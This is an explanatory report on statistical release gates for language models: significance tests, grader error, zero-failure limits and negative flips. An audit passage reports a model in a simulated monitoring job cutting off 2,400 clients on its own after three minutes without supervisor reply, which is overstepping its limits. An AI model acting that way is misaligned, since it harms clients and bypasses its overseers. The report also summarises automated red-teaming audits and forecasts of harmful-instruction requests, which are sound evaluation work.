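When both versions run on the same cases, the developer can ignore every case where both fail severely or neither does. In the 200-case example, this leaves ten cases that got worse and none that got better.

The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if each changed case were equally likely to have got better or worse. The chance that all ten get worse is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A split of ten to nothing in the other direction would be just as extreme, so the chance is doubled, giving a p-value of about 0.002. The test suits a fixed set of cases as well as a random sample, because any difference between two runs of an unchanged model is due to chance and equally likely to go either way.

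The imagined candidate that repaired four severe failures and caused 14 gives a p-value of 0.03. The evidence that it fails more often overall is weaker, even though it broke more cases.

Holding back a candidate only when this test gives a p-value below 0.05 would be a mistake with a small test set. Five new severe failures and no repairs give a p-value of 0.06, so the candidate would pass. Suppose a candidate causes new severe failures in 2% of the cases the developer draws and repairs none, doubling the baseline's rate from 2% to 4%. On 200 cases, this gate would catch it only 21% of the time. A one-sided test, which checks only for deterioration, would need five new failures instead of six and would catch it 37% of the time. The simple limit of four catches such a candidate far more often but gives many more false alarms.

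A significance test would not stop the example's higher mean from misleading the developer, because the gain is statistically significant. The average gain is 0.19 points, and the 200 changes have a standard deviation of 0.76, so the standard error of the average is 0.76 divided by the square root of 200, or 0.054. The gain is about 3.5 standard errors (t = 3.5), well above the usual cutoff of about 2, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.30.

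The rise in the mean and the rise in severe failures are both statistically significant because the candidate is better on average and worse in the tail. Testing more cases would make both findings more certain but would not resolve the conflict between them.

### What the mean detects sooner

The mean has a statistical advantage over the count because it uses every score. Suppose a new candidate scores half a point lower than the baseline on all 200 cases. The mean falls from 7.66 to 7.16, but no case crosses the finding threshold. The count stays at four, and the McNemar test can't detect the drop because it uses only cases that cross the threshold. A developer who checked only the count of severe failures would release a model that was worse on every case.

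According to Miller, a comparison needs about 7.85 × V/d² independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level. V is the variance of the case-by-case differences. If V is 1/9, detecting a difference of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes 969 cases. Miller concludes that a new test set should have at least 1,000 questions.

In the 200-case example, V is 0.58 and d is 0.19, so 126 cases would be enough to detect the gain in the mean. The same formula works for severe failures, since their rate is the mean of zeros and ones. Suppose a candidate raises the rate from 2% to 4% by introducing severe failures on 4% of cases and fixing them on 2%. V is then just under 0.06 and d is 0.02, so the developer needs about 1,200 cases. A set of 200 can therefore be large enough to detect an improvement in the mean but far too small to detect a doubling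 of severe failures.

Whether the count or the mean detects a regression better depends on how widely the damage is spread. Suppose a candidate's scores drop by three points on only 2% of cases, from just above the threshold to well below it. The mean falls by 0.06, and the formula gives 385 cases to detect the fall. The McNemar test on the count needs about 400. If every difference also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean needs about 930 cases, but the count still needs about 400 as long as the noise doesn't push other cases across the threshold. The count is therefore better at detecting a few large drops in noisy scores, while the mean is better for small declines in many cases. A developer who worries about both kinds of regression needs to test both the count and the mean.

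### Related cases and several gates at once

All these calculations assume that cases are independent. Many test sets contain related cases, such as several questions about the same document or one question translated into several languages. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating related questions as groups made the standard error about three times as large.

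Grouping can reverse a count gate's result. If the example's ten new severe failures all came from two documents, the developer would have two pieces of evidence instead of ten. With two groups worse and none better, the McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.5.

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) measures how often a live test raises false alarms when it treats each conversation turn as independent. Ren and Ahn used records of 8,537 turns from 1,136 users of an AI business-analysis agent they run. They randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves as though one had used a new version. The halves differed only by chance, so every alarm was false. The test raised at least one alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift the rates.

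Ren and Ahn's corrected gate compares users instead of turns. They set a threshold for each of seven measures on half the splits and checked the thresholds on the other half, where the seven measures together raised a false alarm in 4.5% of splits.

Ren and Ahn then put artificial defects into one half of the records to find out what the gate could detect. The agent's failure rate had to rise by 3.2 percentage points for the gate to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The rate was normally 3.6% of turns, so the gate would miss a near doubling one time in five. It was much less sensitive to users repeating a request, which had to become 18.1 points more common for the same chance of detection. Ren and Ahn had not yet tried the gate on a real release. Their results apply to one agent's traffic, and they compared different users instead of running the same cases twice.

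Using several gates also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer who gates ten topics separately, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will hold back an unchanged model 40% of the time if the topics are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of gates. With each gate at 0.5%, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the topics aren't independent.

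Using a stricter significance threshold for each topic raises the miss rate. With ten gates, a topic needs nine new severe failures and no repairs to reach significance on the McNemar test. The ten new failures in the example would be enough if they all fell in one topic, but with one in each topic, no topic would come close, even though the set as a whole gives strong evidence of a regression. Testing the total first and using the topics only to look for the cause avoids this increase in misses.

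A real difference may still exist when no result is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, ran each model setup three times on physics problems, and again after changing the numbers or the wording. After correction, no setup showed a significant gap between the original and changed problems. Ran and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the models gain nothing from having seen the originals. Likewise, a developer who finds no significant regression in any topic should not treat that as proof that nothing regressed.

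Testing many candidates has the opposite effect, since each one adds another chance that a candidate passes by luck. Suppose a team tests ten candidates, each with a 4% severe failure rate, on separate samples of 200 cases with a limit of four severe failures. The chance that at least one passes is 63%. The Bonferroni correction for false alarms would make this worse by loosening the limit. The team needs a stricter limit, or a second test of the chosen candidate on cases it has set aside.

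### Critical failures and limits of zero

Some failures are so bad that a developer may want to allow none. Military buyers treat some product faults this way. Under *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, inspectors check samples for ordinary faults but check every item for "critical" ones, those likely to endanger people who use or maintain the product, and reject the lot if they find one. *MIL-C-13864B(EA)* also counts a fault as critical if it could endanger people who depend on the product. According to Liuzza and Pap's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*, the US Defense Department ordered in 1986 that a lot tested by sampling could be accepted outright only if the sample had no defects.

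Similarly, a developer can set one limit for wrong drug doses and another for flat jokes. Ren and Ahn divide their gate this way. They allow no breach of the rules the agent must always follow, and elsewhere they hold back a version only for a significant decline.

A limit of zero failures in a sample is much weaker than checking every item. Dodge and Romig warn that sampling may not suit characteristics of vital importance when inspectors could test every piece. The developer of a language model cannot test every case and has to rely on a sample.

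When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Higher rates would rarely produce a clean result, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 200 cases with no severe failures, the limit is about 1.5%, which could mean 15,000 severe failures in a million requests. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures.

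These cases must be drawn at random from the traffic in question. A clean result on a set of hard cases puts an upper limit on the failure rate for similar cases, but gives no exact limit for ordinary requests.

A limit of zero also raises many false alarms unless failures are very rare. To pass a 200-case test 95% of the time, a model must fail on no more than about one request in 3,900. That rate might be a reasonable requirement for wrong drug doses, but few models would meet it if the limit also covered unfunny jokes.

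### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests will almost certainly not appear in 200 cases, but a model that answers a million requests will fail this way about ten times. Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They use the fact that a model can pass a case and still have some chance of failing it. Two inputs that passed may have failure probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion, but a pass-or-fail count treats them the same.

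For each test input, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the model's output will show some unwanted behaviour. They convert p into the score −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. They extend the line to estimate the score that only one input in 90,000, say, would reach. Then they convert that score back into a probability to forecast p for the worst of 90,000 inputs.

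The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which has a tail index of zero, instead of estimating the index from the data. This avoids the instability that Zhou found in such estimates, but the forecasts will be wrong if the tail has another shape.

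Their main experiment tested Claude models from 2024 on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more than that. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs.

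Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because Jones and colleagues could calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities. Real answers can express the same content in many ways, so in a smaller experiment they sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would produce such an answer more than half the time. But this took at least a million outputs, and the method is meant to reduce testing. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on requests that are unlikely to be among the worst.

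The method assumes that test inputs and real requests come from the same distribution. It doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model's answers or users who find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests they mention as the scale of real use.

A release gate would have to compare forecasts for two versions. In the nearest test of this, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks on a third. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. On this evidence, a gate based on such forecasts might catch a hundredfold rise in the risk from the worst input, but it would probably miss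 a doubling.

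## Measurement studies: graders, thresholds and the choice of hard cases

The calculations so far have assumed that the grader labels every case correctly. Real graders miss some severe failures and flag some tolerable outputs as severe. A grader's sensitivity is the share of severe failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other outputs that it does not flag.

### Grader error and rare failures

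Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are truly severe failures. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% catches eight of them. If its specificity is 98%, it also flags 2% of the other 990 cases, or about 20. The total is about 28 flagged cases, 71% of them false. If a new version has 20 truly severe failures, the same grader flags about 36 cases, an increase of only 28% when the true number has doubled.

The same mistakes barely change the mean score. If a severe failure scores 3 and any other output scores 8, the false flags lower the mean by about 0.10 points and the two misses raise it by 0.01, a net error of about 0.09 on a ten-point scale. The count of severe failures, however, is nearly three times the true number, because the false flags come from 990 cases and the true ones from only ten.

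A relative count gate avoids part of this problem because both versions get about 20 false flags, but the exact number varies by chance. If the grader's mistakes on the two versions are independent, the difference between the reported counts averages 7.8, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. The version with twice as many severe failures would then get a count no higher than the other's about 13% of the time, and the gate would release it. Mistakes that occur on both versions' answers to the same request do less harm because they cancel out in the difference.

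A developer who knows the grader's error rates can try to correct the count. The reported rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-flag rate (one minus the specificity) times the share of cases that are not severe. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders and estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labelled. In the example, the formula gives 0.0078/0.78, or 1%, which is correct.

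For rare failures, the correction needs a very precise estimate of the grader's specificity. Suppose people check 200 good outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged four. The 95% confidence interval for its false-flag rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected count is 29 in 1,000 at the lower figure and negative at the higher one. On one dataset, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

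A grader's error rates can also differ between the versions being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures grader quality by J, the denominator of the formula above, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. Fiedler had models grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's on mathematics questions, and 0.09 and 0.38 on biology questions. Applying the same correction to both models' biology results identified the wrong model as better, with high confidence.

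A much smaller mismatch would distort the result of a count gate. Suppose baseline and candidate each have ten severe failures in 1,000 cases, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of the baseline's other answers and 3% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate writes longer ones. The reported counts would be 28 and 38. That gap is wider than the one produced by a real doubling of severe failures, so a developer should check the grader on labelled outputs from both versions.

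### How graders do on the worst cases

A grader's overall agreement rate is a poor measure of how well it detects rare failures. In the example, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the truth on 99% of the cases. More useful figures are how often a grader misses severe failures and how often it flags good outputs.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reports both. The study starts from 193 correct records of work in a simulated hospital record system, some produced by AI agents and some scripted. Ghafouri copied them and planted one clinical error in each copy, such as a wrong patient or a tenfold dose, to make 416 faulty records. Six open-weight models then graded the correct and faulty records separately. Twelve of the errors belonged to the highest harm level, which covers permanent harm, life-sustaining treatment and death. When asked to examine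 each step, the graders did as follows:

| What the grader saw | Highest-level errors missed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 21% | 54% |
| Answer and the agent's actions | 0% | 39% |
| Answer, actions and the system's replies | 3% | 7% |
| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 6% | 6% |

The second row has a perfect record on dangerous errors, but those graders also flagged 39% of the correct records. A smoke alarm that never stops ringing doesn't miss any fires either. The third row is much better, though with these error rates a test of 1,000 cases with ten severe failures would still produce about 79 flags, 69 of them false. (Those flags were for any error, and a grader told to report only severe ones might raise fewer.)

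Twelve errors and six graders give only 72 verdicts per row, so "3%" means about two misses. No clinician reviewed the harm levels. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, was the only one of the six graders to miss potentially dangerous overdoses, which is a reason not to assume that a specialist grader is safer. Combining the model graders with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors.

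Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a grader on pairs of clinical notes, one faulty and one correct. The grader scored 0.939 on errors the study had planted and 0.827 on errors that physicians had curated. For missing information, both detection and false alarms were much higher on real notes than on the study's test notes.

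Graders in general have difficulty with missing information. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), models and clinicians judged whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. When a model passed an answer that a clinician had called incomplete, its explanation gave no sign that it had detected the missing item in 49% to 77% of cases. Another model classified these explanations, so the percentages include some grader error. Showing the graders examples seemed to help them detect omissions but not judge how serious the omissions were.

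A grader can also detect a failure without affecting the gate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. In 100 simulated conversations, the release gate flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. But its rubric had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the rubric and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check.

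No statistical correction can fix a gate like that. When the reported rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. Planting a few known severe failures in the test and checking whether the gate caught them would have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

### Confirming the flagged cases

Having a person read the flagged cases removes false flags with little effort, but it does little to find severe failures that the grader missed. In the example of ten severe failures in 1,000 cases, a careful reader of the 28 flagged cases would confirm eight. The other two remain among the 972 unflagged cases, and a random check of 100 of those would find neither about 80% of the time.

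A 2026 audit of language models shows how much the count of violations can change when suspected violations are checked. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution, a document on how its Claude models should behave, into 205 testable rules. For each rule, an auditing agent called Petri, run by Claude Opus 4.5, tried to get the tested model to break it in conversations of up to 30 turns. Petri scored each transcript on 38 scales. Other Claude models then reviewed the transcripts that scored high on certain scales and confirmed or dismissed the suspected violations.

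| Model | Transcripts | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of flags confirmed | Worst severity (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 | 36% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 | 33% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 | 41% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 | 45% | 10 |
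| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 58% | 10 |

A gate based on flags would treat Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as equal. After confirmation, Sonnet 4.6 has four violations and Opus 4.6 has seven, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. Their worst severities, 6 and 9, differ more clearly. Opus 4.6 received the 9 in a simulated job monitoring computer systems. After three minutes without an answer from its supervisors, it cut off 2,400 clients because of suspicious activity that was actually a routine backup.

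The share of flags that survive confirmation mostly falls as violations become rarer, as expected, because false flags then make up more of the total. But the evidence is weak because the audit's tables are inconsistent. The trend is absent from another table, which follows transcripts through the two rounds of confirmation and lists five flagged and two confirmed for Sonnet 4.6, and eight flagged and six confirmed for Opus 4.6. A further table rates one Sonnet 4.6 violation at 8, although the main table lists that model's worst as 6.

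The design adds more noise. To save money, the researchers did not repeat the runs for each rule. Petri adapted each conversation to the model's replies, so no two models faced the same cases. Claude models also wrote the scenarios, scored them and confirmed the violations, including violations by other Claude models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists bias towards models of the same family as a known risk of model graders. The researchers checked some of the verdicts by hand, including verdicts on some transcripts that Petri had not flagged.

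They also tried a second tool, SURF, which searches for single prompts that reliably cause violations, and it found some that Petri had missed. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Petri's confirmed violations fell from 15 to 4, but SURF's rose from 101 to 106. SURF's totals depend on how hard it searches and don't estimate a rate. Still, a developer who had run only Petri might have concluded that few violations remained.

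Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. They disagreed on eight conversations, seven of which contained a real defect that one of them had missed. Hiding the grader's verdict from reviewers also matters, because seeing it pulls them towards agreeing. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this problem with its labelling form, which displayed the verdict.

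### Setting and validating a finding threshold

Whether a model passes a relative gate can depend on the finding threshold, so the developer needs a reason for the threshold it chooses. The most direct approach is to have experts mark a sample of outputs as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the scores, then set the threshold at the score that best separates the two groups. The developer can check how well the threshold works on a second sample that was not used to choose it.

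For the expert labels, AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) advises starting with pass or fail, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. This is practitioners' advice rather than an experimental result, but it suits a count gate, which counts failures without measuring how bad each one is.

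*MHSafeEval* (2026) checked its threshold for harm against expert judgment. A model rated the harm in counselling dialogues on a severity scale, and the study counted a rating of 2 or more as harmful. Two experts independently judged 100 dialogues without seeing the model's ratings. The model gave a rating of 2 or more to 91.5% to 95.2% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful, which the study presents as strong agreement.

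In the same study, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, but two raters who labelled dialogues at random in the same proportions would have agreed on well over 60% of them. The sample came entirely from categories of unsafe counselling, and a threshold that calls nearly everything harmful will catch most harm in such a sample. The same threshold could produce many false flags in ordinary use, where harmful replies are much rarer.

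The best threshold also depends on what happens to flagged cases. In the example of ten severe failures in 1,000 cases, a loose threshold might catch 95% of them and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, giving about 109 flags. A strict one might catch 60% and wrongly flag 0.2%, giving eight. The loose threshold suits a developer who can have people read all 109 cases. If nobody reviews the flagged cases, the strict threshold gives a much more accurate count, but it misses four of the ten severe failures.

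Expert labels still don't specify how much harm "unacceptable" covers. Ghafouri instead derived severity from consequences, using rules based on a standard classification of medication errors. The rules place a tenfold overdose at the highest severity level and a tenfold underdose one level below. Failing to replace a patient's magnesium reaches the highest level only if the patient's blood magnesium is under 1.0 mg/dL, so a grader needs the laboratory result to rate the severity of that omission.

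A grader given a ready-made severity scale may use the wrong part of it. The *Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* rates the confusion of minor errors with life-threatening ones as a critical risk, because it is very harmful and hard to notice. It recommends testing graders on known errors across the full range of severity. A developer with a finding threshold of 4 would want most of these test errors to be near 4, where the grader's mistakes change the count.

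Some researchers set the failure threshold relative to a model's own performance. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered mathematics problems by increasing amounts and recorded the first level at which accuracy fell below 80% of the model's accuracy on the originals. This allows fair comparisons between strong and weak models, but as a standard for severe failures it would share the weakness of a relative gate, which accepts a bad baseline.

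A threshold also needs rechecking when the grader or the material changes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the thresholds set on constructed notes gave different error rates on real ones. With new thresholds, the paper's improved grader again caught more omissions than a simpler grader, with half the false alarms.

### One request, many wordings

A test case uses one wording of a request that users will phrase in many ways. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters. They had a model reword questions from six public test sets and kept only the rewordings that other models judged to have the same meaning. Human annotators agreed with these judgements on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. About 20 models then answered each question in at least five wordings.

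For the median model, whether the answer was right depended on the wording for 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The figure was 37% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 20% to 24% for two mathematics tests and one tool-use test. It was only 6% for SimpleQA, because the models got most of those questions wrong regardless of wording.

For the median model, the original wording also gave the opposite result to most of the other wordings on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. In these cases the test records a success where the model usually fails, or a failure where it usually succeeds.

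Random variation between runs explains only part of why a model's answers change when a question is reworded. Two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same wording of a TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while answers to different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Different wordings produced the larger difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set that Faghih and colleagues compared. Repeating one prompt many times therefore makes a model look more dependable than it will be for users who word their questions differently.

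These results concern right and wrong answers, and many of the models were small, so they don't show how often rewording turns a tolerable output into a severe failure. But if a request leads to a severe failure under two of ten common wordings, a test that uses one of the ten at random will miss it 80% of the time. And a developer who trains on the exact test prompt to repair a failure may fix only that wording.

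Testing several wordings of each request takes more runs unless the developer tests fewer requests. Faghih and colleagues found that testing two wordings of half the questions usually estimated a model's average success about as precisely as testing one wording of all of them. Testing fewer requests is riskier when failures are rare, because halving the number of requests also halves the chances of including an unusual one. Different wordings of one request are also related cases, so a significance test should treat them as a group.

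### Choosing the hard cases

Severe failures are rare in ordinary samples, so developers often test models on sets of hard cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one such set, the Production Benchmarks, which measure how often a model avoids content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI made the benchmarks deliberately difficult and built them around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". Model graders score the answers, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

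When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025, it added two test sets, one on emotional dependence and one on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and retrospectively ran the August version on both. On the second set, the August version scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926. The update was aimed at this behaviour, so much of the gain may be real. But OpenAI does not state how many cases each set contains or which models' failures it used to build them, and a set built from the old version's failures would favour the new version even if the two were equally good.

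Part of that advantage is luck. Suppose a model always fails severely on ten requests in a large pool and has a one-in-ten chance of failing severely on each of 100 others. A single run turns up about 20 failures, ten of each kind. If the developer runs the same model again on those 20 requests, it fails on about 11, a 45% drop with no change to the model. Rerunning the baseline on the chosen cases, instead of reusing the run that selected them, removes this bias. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes the same remedy, using separate data for choosing and judging, for the related problem of picking the best-scoring candidate from many.

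The rest of the advantage survives any number of reruns, because two versions fail on different requests. Suppose baseline and candidate each fail severely, every time, on 20 of 1,000 requests, and eight of those are the same. The result depends on which cases the developer keeps:

| Test set | Cases | Baseline's severe failures | Candidate's severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
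| Baseline's failures | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Failures of either version | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| Random sample of the pool | 200 | about 4 | about 4 |

As in the 200-case example, a test set made up of the baseline's failures leaves out the candidate's new ones. Here the candidate appears to have eliminated 60% of the failures, but it has fixed 12 and introduced 12 others.

Collecting the failures of both versions makes the comparison balanced again, because it keeps every case on which they differ. To find those cases, though, the developer has to run both versions on the whole pool and grade all the outputs, so this approach reduces only the amount of human reading. That reduction can be large if experts must confirm each failure. The search also has to be equally thorough for both versions. Combining a month of adversarial testing on the candidate with an old bug list for the baseline would bias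 the set against the candidate.

Fresh random cases favour neither version and can reveal new kinds of failure, but most won't produce a severe failure. At a severe-failure rate of 2%, finding 20 failures takes about 1,000 cases. If the cases come from real use, the count also estimates how often users meet a severe failure. However, a new version will receive somewhat different traffic from the old one, because users may have stopped asking for things the old version did badly and will try things that only the new version can do.

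*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which compares versions of commercial models, compromises by selecting whole test sets for difficulty instead of individual questions. The study tried 30 random questions from each of 11 public test sets on three models, with ten runs per question. To qualify, a test set needed at least 35% of its questions to have a success rate between 10% and 90% for at least one model. The study then sampled questions at random from two of the three chosen sets and used every question in the third, so it never picked a question because a particular model had failed it. It left the trial data out of its results.

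The baseline's old failures are still worth keeping to check whether fixed faults return. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed a later batch of conversations with their ordering agent, several of the 14 new fault patterns were ones the developers had already fixed once. Testing on a set of repaired failures catches these recurrences with little effort. The set works best with its own limit, separate from the comparison between versions, because the baseline's score on it depends on how the developer chose the cases.

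## Controlled comparisons of models on the same cases

Researchers can run two models on the same cases to see which cases an update breaks and whether a tail statistic would pick the same model as the mean. Studies of broken cases have mostly scored answers as right or wrong, while studies of tail statistics need graded scores. This limits what either kind of study shows about severe failures.

### Updates that raise accuracy and break cases

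In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The positive flip rate is the share that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a gain of two points could come from 2% positive flips and no negative ones, or from 12% positive and 10% negative.

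Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, but the two differed on 10.4% of them. Yan and colleagues assumed that half of the differences went each way, which gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with a much more accurate one still broke some cases, giving a negative flip rate of 3%.

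If two models' errors were unrelated, the negative flip rate would equal the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For another pair of retrained classifiers, with error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, that product is 21.1%. The actual rate was 6.44%, so the two models mostly failed on the same images.

Yan and colleagues then trained a new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one got right. Its error rate was 30.47%, almost the same as before, but its negative flip rate fell to 2.35%. Two candidates with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ almost threefold in how many previously correct cases they get wrong, which a gate based on accuracy wouldn't detect.

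Xie and colleagues applied the same measure to language models. They retrained BERT with new random seeds and also replaced it with other models. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points and had a negative flip rate of 2.82%. On a test of about 40,000 cases, that is a net gain of 140 right answers, but also roughly 1,130 cases that the original model got right and the larger one got wrong. Across 20 combinations of task and new model, the negative flip rate was never below 1.98%.

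Chance in training explains part of this. A majority vote of five models cut the negative flip rate by 55.9% on average when the new model was a retrained copy of the same BERT, but by only 20.6% when it was the larger BERT. Voting reduces the effect of chance in training, but it can't remove a lasting difference between two kinds of model.

Some updates also add categories for the model to recognize. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a classifier on some of ImageNet's categories and its replacement on all of them. On images from the old categories, the error rate rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, and the negative flip rate was 9.15%. With one version of their training method, the error rate fell to 24.68%, slightly below the old model's, but the negative flip rate was still 6.09%.

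*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) is the study closest to an ordinary release decision. Sheng and Lu tested five updates within families of language models on six public tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They divide negative flips by the number of questions the old model got right, so their rates are higher than they would be under Yan and colleagues' measure. The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

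| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28%) | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (24%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27%) | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
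| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (25%) | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |

Across all six tests, accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and test, but all 30 had negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong. The new model lost between 2.6% and 55.2% of the old one's right answers. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 lost 365 right answers and gained about 428, a net gain of 63 on 3,000 questions.

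An update's accuracy gain is a poor guide to how many previously right answers become wrong. On GSM8K, the Mistral update gained four times as many points as the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3, but the share of previously right answers it lost was nine times as large.

Some of these losses are due to chance. On GPQA, a hard science test with four options per question, the old models were right only 28% to 33% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If the old model guesses correctly and the new one also guesses, the new one has a three in four chance of being wrong. The new models got wrong 29% to 47% of the questions the old ones had answered correctly, and guessing may account for a good part of that.

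Sheng and Lu also took one answer per question, at a temperature of zero, so a drop in the chance of a right answer from 55% to 45% can count as the same flip as a drop from 100% to 0. They didn't compare the new models with a retrained copy of the old one, so the results don't show how many right answers any retraining would have lost. All the models are small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the newest came out in April 2025.

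Negative flips are also hard to predict. Sheng and Lu calculated how often the old model had been less confident on a random flipped case than on a random case that stayed right. A useless predictor would score 50%. The old model's confidence scored 74% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, but only 44% to 64% on HumanEval, a small programming test. A developer who tested only the cases where the old model was unsure would find many of the multiple-choice regressions. For programming, such a set might be no better than a random sample, although each HumanEval comparison included only 10 to 17 flips.

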